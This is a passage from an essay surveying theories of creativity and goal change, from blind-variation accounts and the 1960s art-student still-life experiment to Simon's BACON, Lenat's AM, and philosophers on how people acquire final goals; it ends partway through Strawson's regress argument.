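Variation is *random* if every variant is equally likely. It is *undirected* if the factors that determine whether a variant survives have no influence on whether it arises. Biologists use "blind" to mean undirected. Some mutations are more common than others, but a mutation does not become more likely because it would help the organism. Variation is *unjustified* if the person who has an idea doesn't know in advance whether it is good. Campbell adopted this last meaning of "blind" in 1974, after complaints that his first account was unclear.

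Kronfeldner's main example is August Kekulé, the German chemist who worked out that the benzene molecule forms a ring. His knowledge of chemistry helped him think of the ring, and he used the same knowledge to judge it. She calls this coupling, because the factors that select an idea also help produce it. Kekulé's knowledge directed his guess, but the guess was still unjustified because he could not be sure it was right. Experts generally do better than novices on problems that need creative solutions, which also suggests that knowledge guides people toward good guesses.

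Popper and Campbell defended the theory against her kind of objection by granting that knowledge guides people but pointing out that people still have to test their guesses. Kronfeldner agrees, but she thinks this reduces a bold theory to the observation that people cannot know an answer before they find it.

Edward Stein and Peter Lipton argued that evolution is also biased by its past. A species with half-formed wings is very unlikely to grow arms instead, just as a chemist is unlikely to propose something that earlier chemists ruled out. Kronfeldner answers that the two biases work differently. The tree a giraffe feeds from helps determine whether a longer neck survives but doesn't influence which mutations occur, whereas Kekulé's knowledge affected both his guess and how he tested it.

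The remaining defence, which goes back to Poincaré, is that a guided idea may be only the visible result of a chaotic unconscious search. This is possible, but the evidence is thin, and Poincaré admitted it was only a hypothesis. Kronfeldner cites experiments by Colleen Seifert and colleagues in which a longer break from a problem did not by itself make a sudden insight more likely. Insights became considerably more likely when people had already got stuck and then came across a chance clue during the break. This fits a mind that is looking for useful clues better than one that combines ideas blindly.

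In 2015, the psychologists Arne Dietrich and Hilde Haider took a middle position. They accepted that creative thought consists of trials and selection but argued that the variation is partly directed, because people can simulate the future. Imagining the outcome of an action gives a person some information about whether it is worth trying. Simonton objects that Dietrich and Haider followed Kronfeldner in treating blindness as all or nothing, and he thinks their account of the brain could easily become part of his theory.

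Simonton's solution is to define blindness by *v* alone, which makes it a matter of degree. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he had four possible arrangements and knew that one of them had to work, so *v* was about 0.25 for each. Kronfeldner would rightly say that Simonton has chosen the unjustified sense of "blind" and given up the biologists' sense. Experiments can settle little of what remains in dispute, since both sides accept that knowledge guides people but doesn't guarantee success.

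Computer programs don't settle whether human creativity works by variation and selection either. Genetic algorithms make varied copies of candidate solutions and keep the best ones, and more recently engineers have used language models to propose the variants. Simonton takes the success of these programs as support in principle for Campbell's theory. Kronfeldner answers that people do not seem to think as these programs do. The programs that come closest to human creative work, such as a painting program used by the artist William Latham, rely heavily on built-in knowledge.

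### The sketches for *Guernica*

In a 2007 study, Simonton argued that Pablo Picasso's 1937 sketches for *Guernica* did not come steadily closer to the finished painting. One would expect them to if Picasso had been correcting his work toward a picture he already had in mind. Picasso produced more variants than he needed, and he sometimes returned to an earlier one after trying others. Simonton took both as signs of blind variation.

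The psychologist Liane Gabora objected to this view of the sketches because, in her view, each sketch changes the criteria for the next. If Picasso judged the third sketch partly by what he had learned from drawing the second, he did not judge the two by the same standard, so it is misleading to say that he chose the better of two competing sketches.

Simonton's later definitions suggest a reply. He allows variants to come one after another, so Picasso need not have had all the candidates at once. Simonton also measures utility when the artist settles on the finished work, so every sketch can be ranked by the final criteria, however much the criteria changed along the way. This reply is consistent but works only in hindsight. If Gabora is right, Picasso could not have used the final criteria halfway through, so they do not explain what he decided then.

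Picasso's return to earlier sketches doesn't show whether his standard changed. Simonton explains such a return with a single standard: a person sets aside a decent idea in the hope of finding a better one, fails to find it, and goes back. But an artist might also go back because his standard has changed and a figure he had rejected now looks right to him. The same sequence of drawings would fit either explanation, so one would need to know what Picasso thought of each sketch when he made it and again later.

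Bishop's drafts illustrate Gabora's point. Her poem changed form as she worked on it and ended up as a villanelle, in which two lines keep returning. Once she had settled on that form, a line good enough to read once might not have been good enough to read four times. She was still rejecting lines by a standard, but the standard had changed. Even if she wanted to write a good poem all along, she could not have known from that goal alone which lines needed to bear repeating until she chose the form.

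### What is left of the theory

By 2022 Simonton had withdrawn several of his additions to Campbell's theory. He had called it Darwinian, although Campbell's paper did not cite Darwin, and he had treated blind variation as random. He had also tested the theory on whole works instead of single ideas, predicting that a person's ratio of successes to attempts would not depend on how much she produced. He now says that this prediction does not bear directly on whether Campbell was right.

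The theory still makes two predictions. People who do not know which ideas will work should produce more ideas than they use, and their later ideas should not be systematically better than their earlier ones. Simonton says the theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people typically got their best ideas at the first attempt. He admits that studies of single cases such as *Guernica* can illustrate the theory but not confirm it. A proper test would need a large, representative sample of well-documented creative episodes, which he says researchers still need to compile.

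Another worry is that the theory is true by definition. *Universal Selection Theory*, though sympathetic to Campbell, raises this worry about his claim that real gains in knowledge must go beyond what people already know. It applies even more clearly to Simonton's formula, which has (1 − *v*) as a factor, so an idea can't be highly creative unless its maker was largely ignorant of its value. Simonton concedes that anyone can reject his theory by rejecting his definition, as Hills and Bird would, given their view of the failed torture device. He replies that originality without usefulness is too easy to achieve to count as creative. Many people will agree, but this is a point about the meaning of "creative", not a discovery about how people think.

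The theory is strongest when it explains fit. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, call variation and selection the form of explanation most suited to such cases. People can find something that suits a situation without knowing beforehand what will, provided that they try enough things and can recognise success. This also explains why experts still make mistakes at the edge of what they know.

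This work gives much less support to the claim that all innovation is correction toward a goal. Simonton excludes from blind variation any procedure in which each attempt directly improves on the error of the last, such as a calculation that gets closer to the answer at each step. This would also exclude the torpedo's steering. If Simonton is right, the most creative ideas are those that depend least on what a person already knows will work. Kronfeldner's criticism supports the goal-directed view more, because Kekulé's problem and his knowledge of chemistry guided him toward the ring before he had tested it. But her argument is about how people reach solutions, and it doesn't address where their problems come from.

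One could try to complete the reduction by saying that earlier rounds of variation and selection also produced the standards. Campbell held roughly this view, and saw trial and error in thought as part of a hierarchy that also includes trial and error in perception and movement. Such a history eventually leads back to natural selection, which has given people hunger, pain and perhaps curiosity without aiming at anything. Variation and selection would then account for a person's standards, but most of that history would not have been error correction, because for most of it nobody had a goal to correct toward.

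## 1973 to 1988: finding a problem and solving one

Variation and selection may explain how a person reaches a solution, but they don't explain how she finds the problem. Jacob Getzels, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, thought that creative scientists stand out less for solving problems than for seeing new ones. He distinguished presented problems from discovered ones. With a presented problem, such as a school exercise, people already know the question, the method and the answer. With a discovered problem, the solver must first work out what the problem is, and she can't tell what would count as a good answer until she does. Many tasks fall in between.

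In the 1960s Getzels and his student Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tried to observe people finding problems. *The Creative Vision* (Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi, 1976) describes an older view of thinking, in which new ideas come from old ones by trial and error and higher forms of thought differ from lower ones only in degree. Their own work focused on what a person does before she has a definite problem to solve.

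### Thirty-one still lifes

*The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014) reprints the two men's 1971 report of their main experiment. Thirty-one male students in the last two years of a leading art school took part, one at a time. Each student found 27 objects on a table, including an antique book, a bunch of grapes, a gear shift and a floppy velvet hat. He arranged any he liked on a second table and drew, with no time limit, until he thought the drawing was finished. An observer took notes and photographs.

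The researchers scored three things that each student did before he began to draw:

- how many of the objects he touched
- how unusual his choices were, judged by how few of the other students used the same objects
- how closely he explored the objects, with 1 point for simply moving them, 2 for such things as feeling their weight, 3 for experimenting with them (looking through the prism, say, or folding the hat), and 5 for doing both of the last two

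Each student then got one point, plus another for each measure on which he scored above the median, so totals ran from 1 to 4. A student who handled and explored many objects but chose the popular ones would score 3. Three further measures covered the drawing stage: how late the drawing's final structure appeared, whether he switched materials or rearranged the objects, and how far he departed from the arrangement in front of him.

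Five artists and critics rated the drawings for originality, craftsmanship and overall value without knowing who drew them. In the correlations below, 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Originality | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|
| Objects touched | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Unusual choices | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Exploration | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| **Total before drawing** | 0.54 | 0.28 |
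| Lateness of final structure | 0.08 | −0.18 |
| Switching or rearranging | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Departures from the arrangement | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| **Total while drawing** | 0.38 | 0.12 |

With a correlation of 0.54, the score for behaviour before drawing statistically accounts for about 29% of the variation in judged originality. The correlation is a rough estimate because there were only 31 students, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.75.

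People usually repeat a slightly different finding. In his introduction to the 2014 collection, Csikszentmihalyi recalls that experts preferred drawings that ended up looking nothing like their first strokes. The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* contrasts students who quickly settled on an outline with those who spent much of their time finding a visual problem, and says they all had a one-hour limit, which the original report rules out. But the measure closest to this story, how late the final structure appeared, had almost no correlation with originality. The students who made original drawings did explore more beforehand and change more of what they saw.

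There are other reasons for caution. The judges agreed only weakly with one another, and the reliability of their combined originality ratings was 0.69. Nobody compared the observer's notes with a second observer's. Part of the result may also follow from how one measure was defined, because a student who picks an odd object will probably draw an odd picture. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels warned against concluding that touching many objects causes originality, and they doubted that the same behaviour would have won praise in periods that valued originality less.

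Accounts of the students' later careers are less reliable. According to Boing Boing's *A 1964 art school study predicted who would still be painting*, the researchers traced 27 of the 31 students five years after graduation and found that eight of the 11 lowest-ranked problem finders had left art altogether. *Problem finding in art*, a page from the Dutch arts university HKU, reports that they traced all 31 and that about half had stopped. If they traced only 27, the four missing men could noticeably change a comparison between groups of about ten. HKU also reports that a researcher named Moore replicated the findings in 1985 with middle-school writers.

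A career in art depends on much besides finding good problems. Csikszentmihalyi writes that eighteen years after graduation, some of the most promising students were working in real estate or remodelling houses, and one was a plumbing contractor. The women in the wider project had outscored the men on creativity tests, and their teachers had rated them more promising. But none of the women was exhibiting, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established.

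The experiment provides evidence that people shape a problem while they work on it. One artist chose the grapes because they reminded him of summers at his uncle's vineyard in Michigan, which his instructions hadn't asked him to consider. But the researchers had assigned the task of making a drawing. The artist invented a more specific goal within that task, and nothing in the results suggests that any student gave up the assigned goal or took on a new final one.

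### Designing a house

Herbert Simon, who co-created the General Problem Solver, had already argued that open tasks of this kind need no special form of thinking. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists the usual requirements for a well-structured problem: a definite test for a solution, a way to represent every state and move the solver might consider, and few enough states and moves to make the computation practicable. Even chess does not meet these requirements in practice. Nobody can calculate the best move in most positions, so a player relies on an estimate and has to redefine her problem whenever her opponent replies unexpectedly.

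Designing a house falls much further short. The architect has no definite test for a good house, and he could not list in advance every structure and material he might think of, which for Simon included ice and camel hides. Simon suggested that he proceeds roughly like this:

1. The client describes her family's needs and states a budget.
2. The word "house" brings to the architect's mind a floor plan and a structure. "Structure" brings to mind support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and "utilities" brings to mind plumbing, heating and wiring.
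3. When he reaches the heating, he recalls or looks up what a heating system must do. In Simon's example it must keep the house at 70 degrees when it is −5 outside, with walls that lose heat at a known rate.
4. He now has a small problem with a definite test. Suppose the walls and roof cover 2,000 square feet and each square foot loses 0.1 BTU (a unit of heat) per hour for every degree of difference. The system must then supply 2,000 × 0.1 × 75 = 15,000 BTU per hour.
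5. He solves that problem and moves on to the next, which may bring further requirements to mind.

Simon summarized the problem as "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". A program could work in the same way by combining means-ends analysis with a memory that keeps supplying new requirements. He compared this with how the British Admiralty designed a battleship in the 1920s. Some fourteen departments each worked on a fairly definite problem, such as guns, engines or wiring.

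He had no program that could design a house, and he acknowledged that existing programs lacked the large memory his proposal needed. He argued that designing one requires no new kind of mechanism. His argument fits the art students well enough, since a student who turns a prism over in his hands is collecting information that may change his problem.

Simon also described how the process can go wrong. The architect may forget an early requirement while satisfying a later one, and some sensible requirements may never occur to him. An architect who begins with the façade will produce a different kind of house from one who begins with the rooms. So the goal "design a house" does not determine the finished house, even for an architect who corrects every error he notices. Much depends on which requirements he thinks of and in what order. He solves each small problem by correcting errors toward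 a goal, but he usually adds a requirement because something reminded him of it, not because an earlier attempt failed.

Most of those requirements come from his client, his training or his reference books, so a critic could say that he only retrieves other people's goals. Simon did allow for newer goals, because an architect who builds a model may notice unplanned relations between its parts. He could then start to care about, say, the way two rooms share the evening light, although neither his client nor his teachers mentioned it.

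### BACON and the argument of 1988

In the 1980s Simon and his colleagues studied scientific discovery with a program called BACON, which looks for laws in numerical data. Three of its rules show how it works. If two quantities rise together, it examines their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it examines their product. If a quantity stays constant, BACON reports a law.

Take three imaginary planets, where *D* is a planet's distance from the sun and *P* is the time it takes to go round.

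| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program computes *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is constant. This is Kepler's third law of planetary motion.

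Simon argued that if such a program starts from essentially the same conditions as a scientist did and makes the same discovery, its processes are sufficient to make that discovery and so are a possible explanation of how the scientist made it.

Csikszentmihalyi (1988) attacked this argument in *Motivation and Creativity*, published in the journal *New Ideas in Psychology*. He called it a mystification to claim that creative thinking is nothing but problem solving, partly because the programs did not start from realistic conditions. Liu (1996), a design researcher who tried to reconcile the two men's views, reports three of Csikszentmihalyi's objections: creativity lies chiefly in finding problems; in a discovered problem, the question, the method and the correct solution are all unknown at the start; and the hardest part is recognising a solution and proving it to others.

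The first two objections describe BACON accurately. Whoever gave it the columns for *D* and *P* had already decided that planets were worth studying and that distance and period belonged together. Csikszentmihalyi later wrote, in summary, that Simon had turned a discovered problem into a presented one. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) came close to conceding the point about data. He wrote that a person needs data that a formula might fit before she can fit one, and compared this to a recipe for rabbit stew that begins "first catch the rabbit".

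Simon replied in the same journal that finding a problem is itself a form of problem solving. He had given an example the year before from his own student days. In 1935, for a professor's research project, he studied how Milwaukee ran its public playgrounds. Two units of the city administration were competing for money, one to maintain the grounds and the other to pay activity leaders. Economics had taught Simon to expect officials to divide the budget so that the last dollar spent on each brought the same return. He saw no sign that anyone thought about it that way, and when he tried to do so himself, he could not see how to compare an attractive playground with a good leader. That left him with a new question about how people make decisions when they cannot do what economic theory requires.

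Simon attributed this to surprise. He had a theory, his observations contradicted it, and the contradiction gave him a problem. He and Deepak Kulkarni had written a program, KEKADA, that works similarly. It forms expectations about experiments and looks for an explanation when a result violates them. They used it to simulate the biochemist Hans Krebs's discovery of how the body makes urea. Simon admitted that they had not investigated what else KEKADA would need to arrive at his own 1935 question.

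KEKADA answers the claim that no program could find a problem, because it finds one whenever an experiment's result differs from what it predicted. That claim still applies to BACON, which never had to find a problem. KEKADA also doesn't explain why a person follows up one surprise and ignores many others. It pursues surprising results because its programmers wrote it to, though scientists don't choose their curiosity either.

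Simon's account offers less support than one might expect for the view that innovation is always correction toward a goal. He imagined someone who goes up a mountain to gather wildflowers and finds gold. He asked whether she must have needed gold all along, or whether it is enough that shiny yellow things attract attention. If attracting attention is enough, she can arrive at a new goal because she tends to notice certain things, and that tendency isn't a standard by which she was judging her flower-gathering.

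Liu proposed to treat finding a problem, finding a method and finding a solution as three separate searches, with BACON as a model of the last. This settles part of the dispute, since Simon can be right about the kind of process involved and Csikszentmihalyi can be right that BACON performed little of it. The objection about convincing others raises a separate question, whether a community accepts an idea as creative, because a person working alone on an island could still find a new problem.

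### AM and its score for interestingness

AM had gone further than BACON in choosing what to work on. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote the program for his 1976 doctoral thesis. It began with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts, mostly about sets and lists, and about 250 heuristic rules. Nobody gave it a theorem to prove or a result to reach.

AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, looking for a pattern or defining a new concept. Its rules attached reasons to each task and rated those reasons. AM scored each task by combining these ratings with a measure of how interesting the concept was. It then did the task with the highest score and added any new tasks that resulted to the list. A user could also steer AM toward a concept by showing interest in it.

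Its route to prime numbers went roughly as follows:

1. AM tested pairs of lists to see whether they were equal and found that very few were.
2. One of its rules recommends loosening a concept that has very few examples. AM loosened "equal" and arrived at "the same length".
3. By treating all lists of the same length as one thing, it arrived at the counting numbers.
4. It went on to addition, multiplication and divisors.
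5. Another rule recommends looking at extreme cases. AM looked at numbers with very few divisors, and those with exactly two are the primes.

It also conjectured that every number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, and it arrived at Goldbach's conjecture. It could not prove anything. Mathematicians already knew everything named here.

In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna published a critique in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that Lenat's descriptions of AM did not always match the details he had published. Some of the rules behind the most impressive results, including the step to numbers, looked so specialised that it was hard to see what else they were for. If a programmer writes a rule with a particular discovery in mind, that discovery is poor evidence that the program can make discoveries on its own.

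Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same volume with an explanation that was in some ways more damaging. AM stored its concepts as short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp and made new ones by altering the code. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change to a mathematical definition often produces another meaningful one. For instance, the Lisp test for equal lists checks that the first items match and then does the same for the rest. Removing the check on the items leaves a test for equal length. Lenat's choice of Lisp had therefore given AM a search space in which good ideas were unusually close together. The advantage faded as AM moved away from its starting concepts.

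Mathematicians depend on such help too. Modern notation lets a student take steps in an afternoon that were very hard for the ancient Greeks, and her teachers tell her which results are interesting. But she can come to think her teachers were wrong about that. AM could invent concepts and set itself tasks about them, but it could not revise the rules that scored them.

### When a deeper goal explains a change

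Someone who thinks all innovation is correction toward a goal can answer all these cases the same way. On this view, when an art student abandons one composition for another, or a potter turns a slumped vase into a bowl, the change serves a deeper goal, such as making something interesting. This higher-goal reply is sometimes a good explanation. One can test it by asking whether anyone could have identified the deeper goal before the change, and whether that goal rules out anything the person might have done instead.

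Suppose a client asks for a house in which her mother, who uses a wheelchair, can reach every room. The architect plans two storeys with a lift, learns that the lift costs too much, and switches to a single storey. The client stated the deeper goal in advance, so we could have predicted a change of this kind and ruled out a switch to three storeys with stairs. We can also predict that he will reconsider the second storey if she finds more money. The reply is correct in this case, and the single storey was an instrumental goal.

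AM passes even more easily, because anyone with the code and enough patience could have calculated which task it would do next. The same scoring rules governed AM throughout, even when it moved from lists to numbers in what looks like a change of interest.

Simon's career is a harder case. Simon wrote that the broad problem he found in 1935, how to account for human rationality, had lasted him 52 years and that he had never needed another. Someone who knew about this problem could have expected him to study how people choose chess moves or solve puzzles. But in the same paper he describes returning over many years to a regularity in word counts. The second most common word in a book occurs about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. City populations show a similar pattern. He compared it to an itch that needed scratching now and then, and he eventually explained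 it with a model of chance processes that has no obvious connection with rationality. So his proposed deeper goal makes predictions, and at least one of them seems to fail. A broader goal, such as "explain surprising things", would cover both lines of work, but it would also have covered almost anything else a scientist might have done.

"Make something interesting" has the same weakness when it is the only explanation of what an art student did. Whether he keeps the prism or drops it and draws the grapes, we can say he chose what he found more interesting. No behaviour could count against this explanation, so it cannot be evidence that a fixed goal guided him. The phrase worked for AM only because Lenat had written down what "interesting" meant before the program ran.

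A researcher could try something similar with the student by showing him pairs of other people's drawings, asking which he finds more interesting, and using his answers to predict which of his own sketches he will abandon. If she predicts well, the deeper goal has explained something. If she predicts badly, a defender may say that the student's idea of what is interesting changed while he was drawing. That is possible, and close to what Gabora said about Picasso's sketches, but the defender would then be giving up the claim that one standard directed the work from the beginning.

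Also, even if every change of goal served some deeper goal, it would not follow that a single goal lay behind all of them. A woman might change jobs for the sake of her family and later leave her family for the sake of her religion. Each change has a reason, but the two reasons conflict, and she may have come to care about religion only after the first change.

People who believe that someone has adopted a new final goal also need a test, since they could make their claim just as safe from refutation by calling every change of plan a new goal. One test is whether the person continues the new pursuit after it stops serving the old goal. Suppose a painter takes up etching to pay for her paints. Years later she no longer needs the money, and the etching takes time from her painting, but she carries on. If she were etching only to support her painting, she would stop. Someone who denies that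 she has a new final goal can suggest that she now etches for enjoyment, but then she should stop when she no longer enjoys it. If she continues through several miserable years, they have to propose another goal and say what she would do if she had it. AM would fail the first stage of this test, because it leaves a topic as soon as another task has a higher score.

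## 1962 to 2018: whether people can choose their final goals

A painter who once etched only to pay for her paints, but keeps etching after it stops paying for them, seems to have gained a final goal. Philosophers disagree about whether she could have reasoned her way to it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle remarked that people deliberate about means, not about ends, or goals. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. On the usual reading, given in the lecture *The Psychology of Moral Action*, a person already desires some end and deliberates until she finds the means most likely to achieve it. This describes a doctor at work quite well, but the same doctor may also wonder whether to give up medicine.

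The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in 1739 that reason is the slave of the passions. A sick man can learn by reasoning that his medicine doesn't work, but in Hume's view reasoning alone cannot make him want to be well. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) quotes Bertrand Russell's 1954 version of this view, that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends." Hume could accept that the painter has a new final goal, but he would say that she got it from habit or pleasure and that no argument alone could have given it to her.

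Immanuel Kant thought that reason can do more than serve desires, because a rational being can give herself a law. She asks whether everyone could act on the principle she is considering. A man who wants to borrow money by making a false promise finds that his principle fails this test, since nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. He then has a reason not to make the promise, whatever he wants. Kant also thought that reason prescribes two ends to everybody, one's own perfection and the happiness of others, but these don't settle whether the painter should etch.

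### Weighing goals and making them precise

In 1962 the Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai published "Deliberation Is of Ends", a paper whose title directly contradicts Aristotle's remark. He pointed out that people care about many things at once, and any means to one of them harms some of the others. Someone who sets out to choose a means therefore often has to reconsider the end. Suppose a man wants a seat on the town council and learns that his best chance is to spread a rumour about a friend. He has to ask how much the seat matters to him, and he may decide that he no longer wants it. This shows how deliberation can lead someone to drop a goal, but not how it can lead him to gain one, because the man already cared about both the seat and the friend.

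The American philosopher Henry Richardson concentrated on goals that are too vague to act on. In *Rational Deliberation of Ends* he argued that a person can rationally make a goal more specific, including an ultimate end, by looking for the version that best fits her other commitments. Suppose a teacher wants to be fair. She starts by marking every pupil's work by the same rule, then notices that the rule penalises a girl who missed a month through illness. She decides that being fair means giving each pupil an equal chance to show what she can do. The teacher has corrected an error, but she has also changed her standard, since the marks were correct by the old one.

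Aristotle may have had something similar in mind. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, suggests that when Aristotle says choices reveal character, he means that people's choices express their different specifications of the human end. On this reading, a self-indulgent man's choices show what he mistakenly thinks a good life is.

Schmidtz doubts that this kind of deliberation reaches final goals. The teacher never asks whether to care about fairness, just as a man can wonder which tie would go with his suit without questioning the suit itself. The objection works in the teacher's case, but it is weaker when the change is large. A woman who at first thinks a good life is a comfortable one, and later thinks it is a useful one, has kept little of her original goal except the word "good".

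### Wanting to want something

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. He accepted that many animals want things and that some may even deliberate. In one of his examples, a doctor who treats drug addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand his patients better, but does not want to act on it.

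Frankfurt said that someone has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one she acts on. He imagined an addict who craves a drug but also wants to stay off it, and who wants to act on the desire to stay off it. If he does, he has the will he wants. Another addict might have the same two desires and not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt called such an addict a wanton, and thought a wanton could still reason well about how to get what it wants.

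This explains how a person can take sides between goals, but the unwilling addict had both of his desires before he took a side. Wanting to have a desire doesn't produce it, either. Agnes Callard, whose own theory came much later, objects that endorsing a desire doesn't necessarily make it stronger, so the addict may be just as divided afterwards.

It is also unclear why his second-order volition should count as more truly his than his craving, since it is one more desire and he could doubt it too. Frankfurt later put more weight on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her desires. Wholeheartedness does end the doubts, though a strict enough upbringing could presumably have produced it. That would not have worried Frankfurt much, because he thought a person's freedom depends on how her desires are related now and not on where they came from.

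### Kate becomes a surgeon

In "Choosing Ends", first published in 1994, David Schmidtz tries to show that ordinary reasoning about means is enough for choosing a final goal. Besides instrumental and final goals, he recognises constitutive goals, such as a two-mile run when the run is itself that day's exercise. He adds a fourth kind, which he calls maieutic, after the Greek for midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic goal by coming to have other goals.

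His example is Kate, who becomes a surgeon.

1. As a teenager, Kate has no idea what she wants to do with her life, but she wants to settle on a career.
2. She decides on surgery. By doing so she achieves the goal of settling on a career.
3. Having achieved that goal, she no longer has it to pursue.
4. She goes to medical school and works as a surgeon, and she now pursues surgery for its own sake.

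Choosing surgery was a means to something Kate already wanted, but pursuing surgery is not. If Schmidtz is right, a new goal that a person reaches by way of an older one need not go on serving the older one, so the two claims about human creativity and human goals can both be true of her. Kate may have imagined several careers and rejected them as unsuitable, which is error correction toward a goal, and still have ended up with a new final goal.

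One objection is that people must pursue a goal for the same reason they chose it. Schmidtz answers that this is a claim about psychology, and probably false. He says that his devotion to writing may have helped him get a university job, and that he may have known it would when he began to develop a taste for writing. He asks whether it is plausible that he would have to stop wanting to write once he retired.

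A critic could also say that Kate must still want a career, or she would give up surgery. Schmidtz replies that someone can value a thing without having it as a goal. He values his car, but it becomes a goal only if, say, he parks it on a hill and the brake fails. Kate likewise values having a career, but it is no longer a goal because she already has one.

The more difficult objection concerns the broader goal of finding something to live for. Schmidtz thinks people pursue this goal when they choose a career, a spouse or a cause. They never finish pursuing it, so perhaps Kate loves her husband only because he gives her someone to live for. Schmidtz imagines that the husband dies in a car accident. If the objection were right, Kate's devotion would end when it no longer served its purpose, and she would go back to looking for a husband, much as she did before she met him. But she remains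 devoted to the man she lost, and it may be a long time before she can want to look for anyone else. Her devotion outlasts the purpose it supposedly served, so it passes the same test as the painter's etching.

Kate could have chosen badly. Schmidtz offers some rough guides, such as whether a pursuit suits her talents and whether it is demanding enough to hold her interest. She likes playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it is unlikely to give her the sense of competence that surgery does. These guides are less useful once a choice has changed the person who judges it. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the ability to care about anything else. By his present standard, he has chosen perfectly. Schmidtz thinks we may still criticise the choice if the man has less to live for than he could have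 had, though he may not be able to tell.

Schmidtz presents his account as a possibility and says it is hard to know whether everyone's goals develop this way. Some people are gripped by a final goal without ever choosing one. He thinks that even then we can ask whether acquiring the goal served something else they wanted. So his argument is better evidence that people can choose final goals for reasons than that they often do.

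### Learning to value something

Kate understood roughly what a surgeon's life would offer her, but in her 2018 book *Aspiration*, Callard considers people who want to acquire a value they do not yet grasp. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she rejects the common explanation that parents and events shaped such people, because it leaves out the work they did. She also rejects the common explanation that they decided to change. When she was working her way toward philosophy, she says, she didn't really know what a philosopher was, and by the time she knew enough to decide, she was one. She thinks the process is more like learning than deciding.

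Callard's main example is a student who wants to love classical music but can't yet hear what is so good about it, so she takes a music appreciation class. Wanting a good grade gets her to sit down and listen. If this were her only reason, she would stop when the class ended. But she is embarrassed that grades matter to her, and she is trying to become someone who listens for the sake of the music. Callard calls the student's reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a reason she does not fully have yet. It is based partly on what she wants now and partly on what she will care about later.

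Callard distinguishes aspiration, which is trying to acquire a new desire, from ambition, which is trying to satisfy a desire one already has. An ambitious person who sets out to make a million dollars, for example, believes he knows exactly what he will get from it.

A follower of Hume will say that the student already has a suitable desire, the desire to love music. Callard denies that the student's dissatisfaction with her own motives is just another desire. She compares the student to an arrow in flight, and argues that a list of the arrow's positions, however long, leaves out the fact that it is moving. The comparison may not help Callard much, because physicists describe an arrow's motion by giving its position at every moment, and many philosophers consider that description complete.

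The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* makes another objection to Callard's book, that her aspirants have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them. Most people who come to love music probably enjoyed a few tunes first. If so, ordinary enjoyment explains why they began, and Callard's theory is needed only for what they learned afterwards. They could still end up with a final goal they did not have at the start.

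Callard's account also bears on error correction. In a passage she quotes from the book, aspirants repeat the same thing until they get it right, "without knowing in advance what 'right' is". This is trial and error, but the student is learning the standard while she tries to meet it. Even if we say that she has had the goal of loving music all along, she can't use that goal to judge which of two performances is better, and she has to rely on a teacher's opinion until she can hear the difference herself.

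Callard holds that nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiring is a way of learning what is valuable and people cannot learn something false. Her theory is about how people come to value things that deserve it. A general explanation of goal change also has to cover a man who trains himself to enjoy cruelty, because he too ends up with a new final goal.

### When the reasons run out

Sometimes a person understands her options well and still can't find a decisive reason to choose any of them. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that the options in such cases need not be equally good. Suppose someone is choosing between careers in banking and graphic art, and neither seems better. If the two were equal, adding $500 a month to the banker's salary should make banking the better choice, but often it doesn't. Chang calls such careers "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither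 is better and they are not equal.

In Chang's view, a person can then commit herself to one of the options, and her commitment gives her a new reason to pursue it. If she commits herself to drawing, she becomes someone who has this kind of reason to draw but not to work in banking. She may later turn down a well-paid job at the bank because of it.

Schmidtz deals with the same situation more cautiously. He compares it to buying a car when no model is clearly best. At some point staying undecided is worse than choosing, so it becomes rational to pick a car. It can likewise be rational for Kate to pick a career and hope to grow into it. Schmidtz thinks she has a reason to choose *something*, while Chang thinks her commitment also creates a reason in favour of what she chose.

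Chang's proposal might seem to let people justify anything by committing themselves to it. But she limits this power to cases in which the other reasons have run out, so nobody can use it to make a bad option good. That still leaves the question of why the artist committed herself to drawing. If she had a reason, her reasons had not run out, and if she had none, the choice looks arbitrary. Chang would say that the choice was an exercise of the artist's will and therefore hers, but someone can still ask why she willed it.

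### The regress

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, turns questions like these into a general argument. He writes about whether people are responsible for what they do, but the same reasoning applies to final goals.

1. To choose a final goal for a reason, a person needs some standard to choose by. Strawson calls such standards principles of choice, and counts preferences, values and ideals among them. Call hers P1.
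2. If she did not choose P1, then her choice of goal depends on a standard that she simply had.
3. If she did choose P1 for a reason, she needed an earlier standard, P2, to choose it by.
4. The same is true of P2, and so on.
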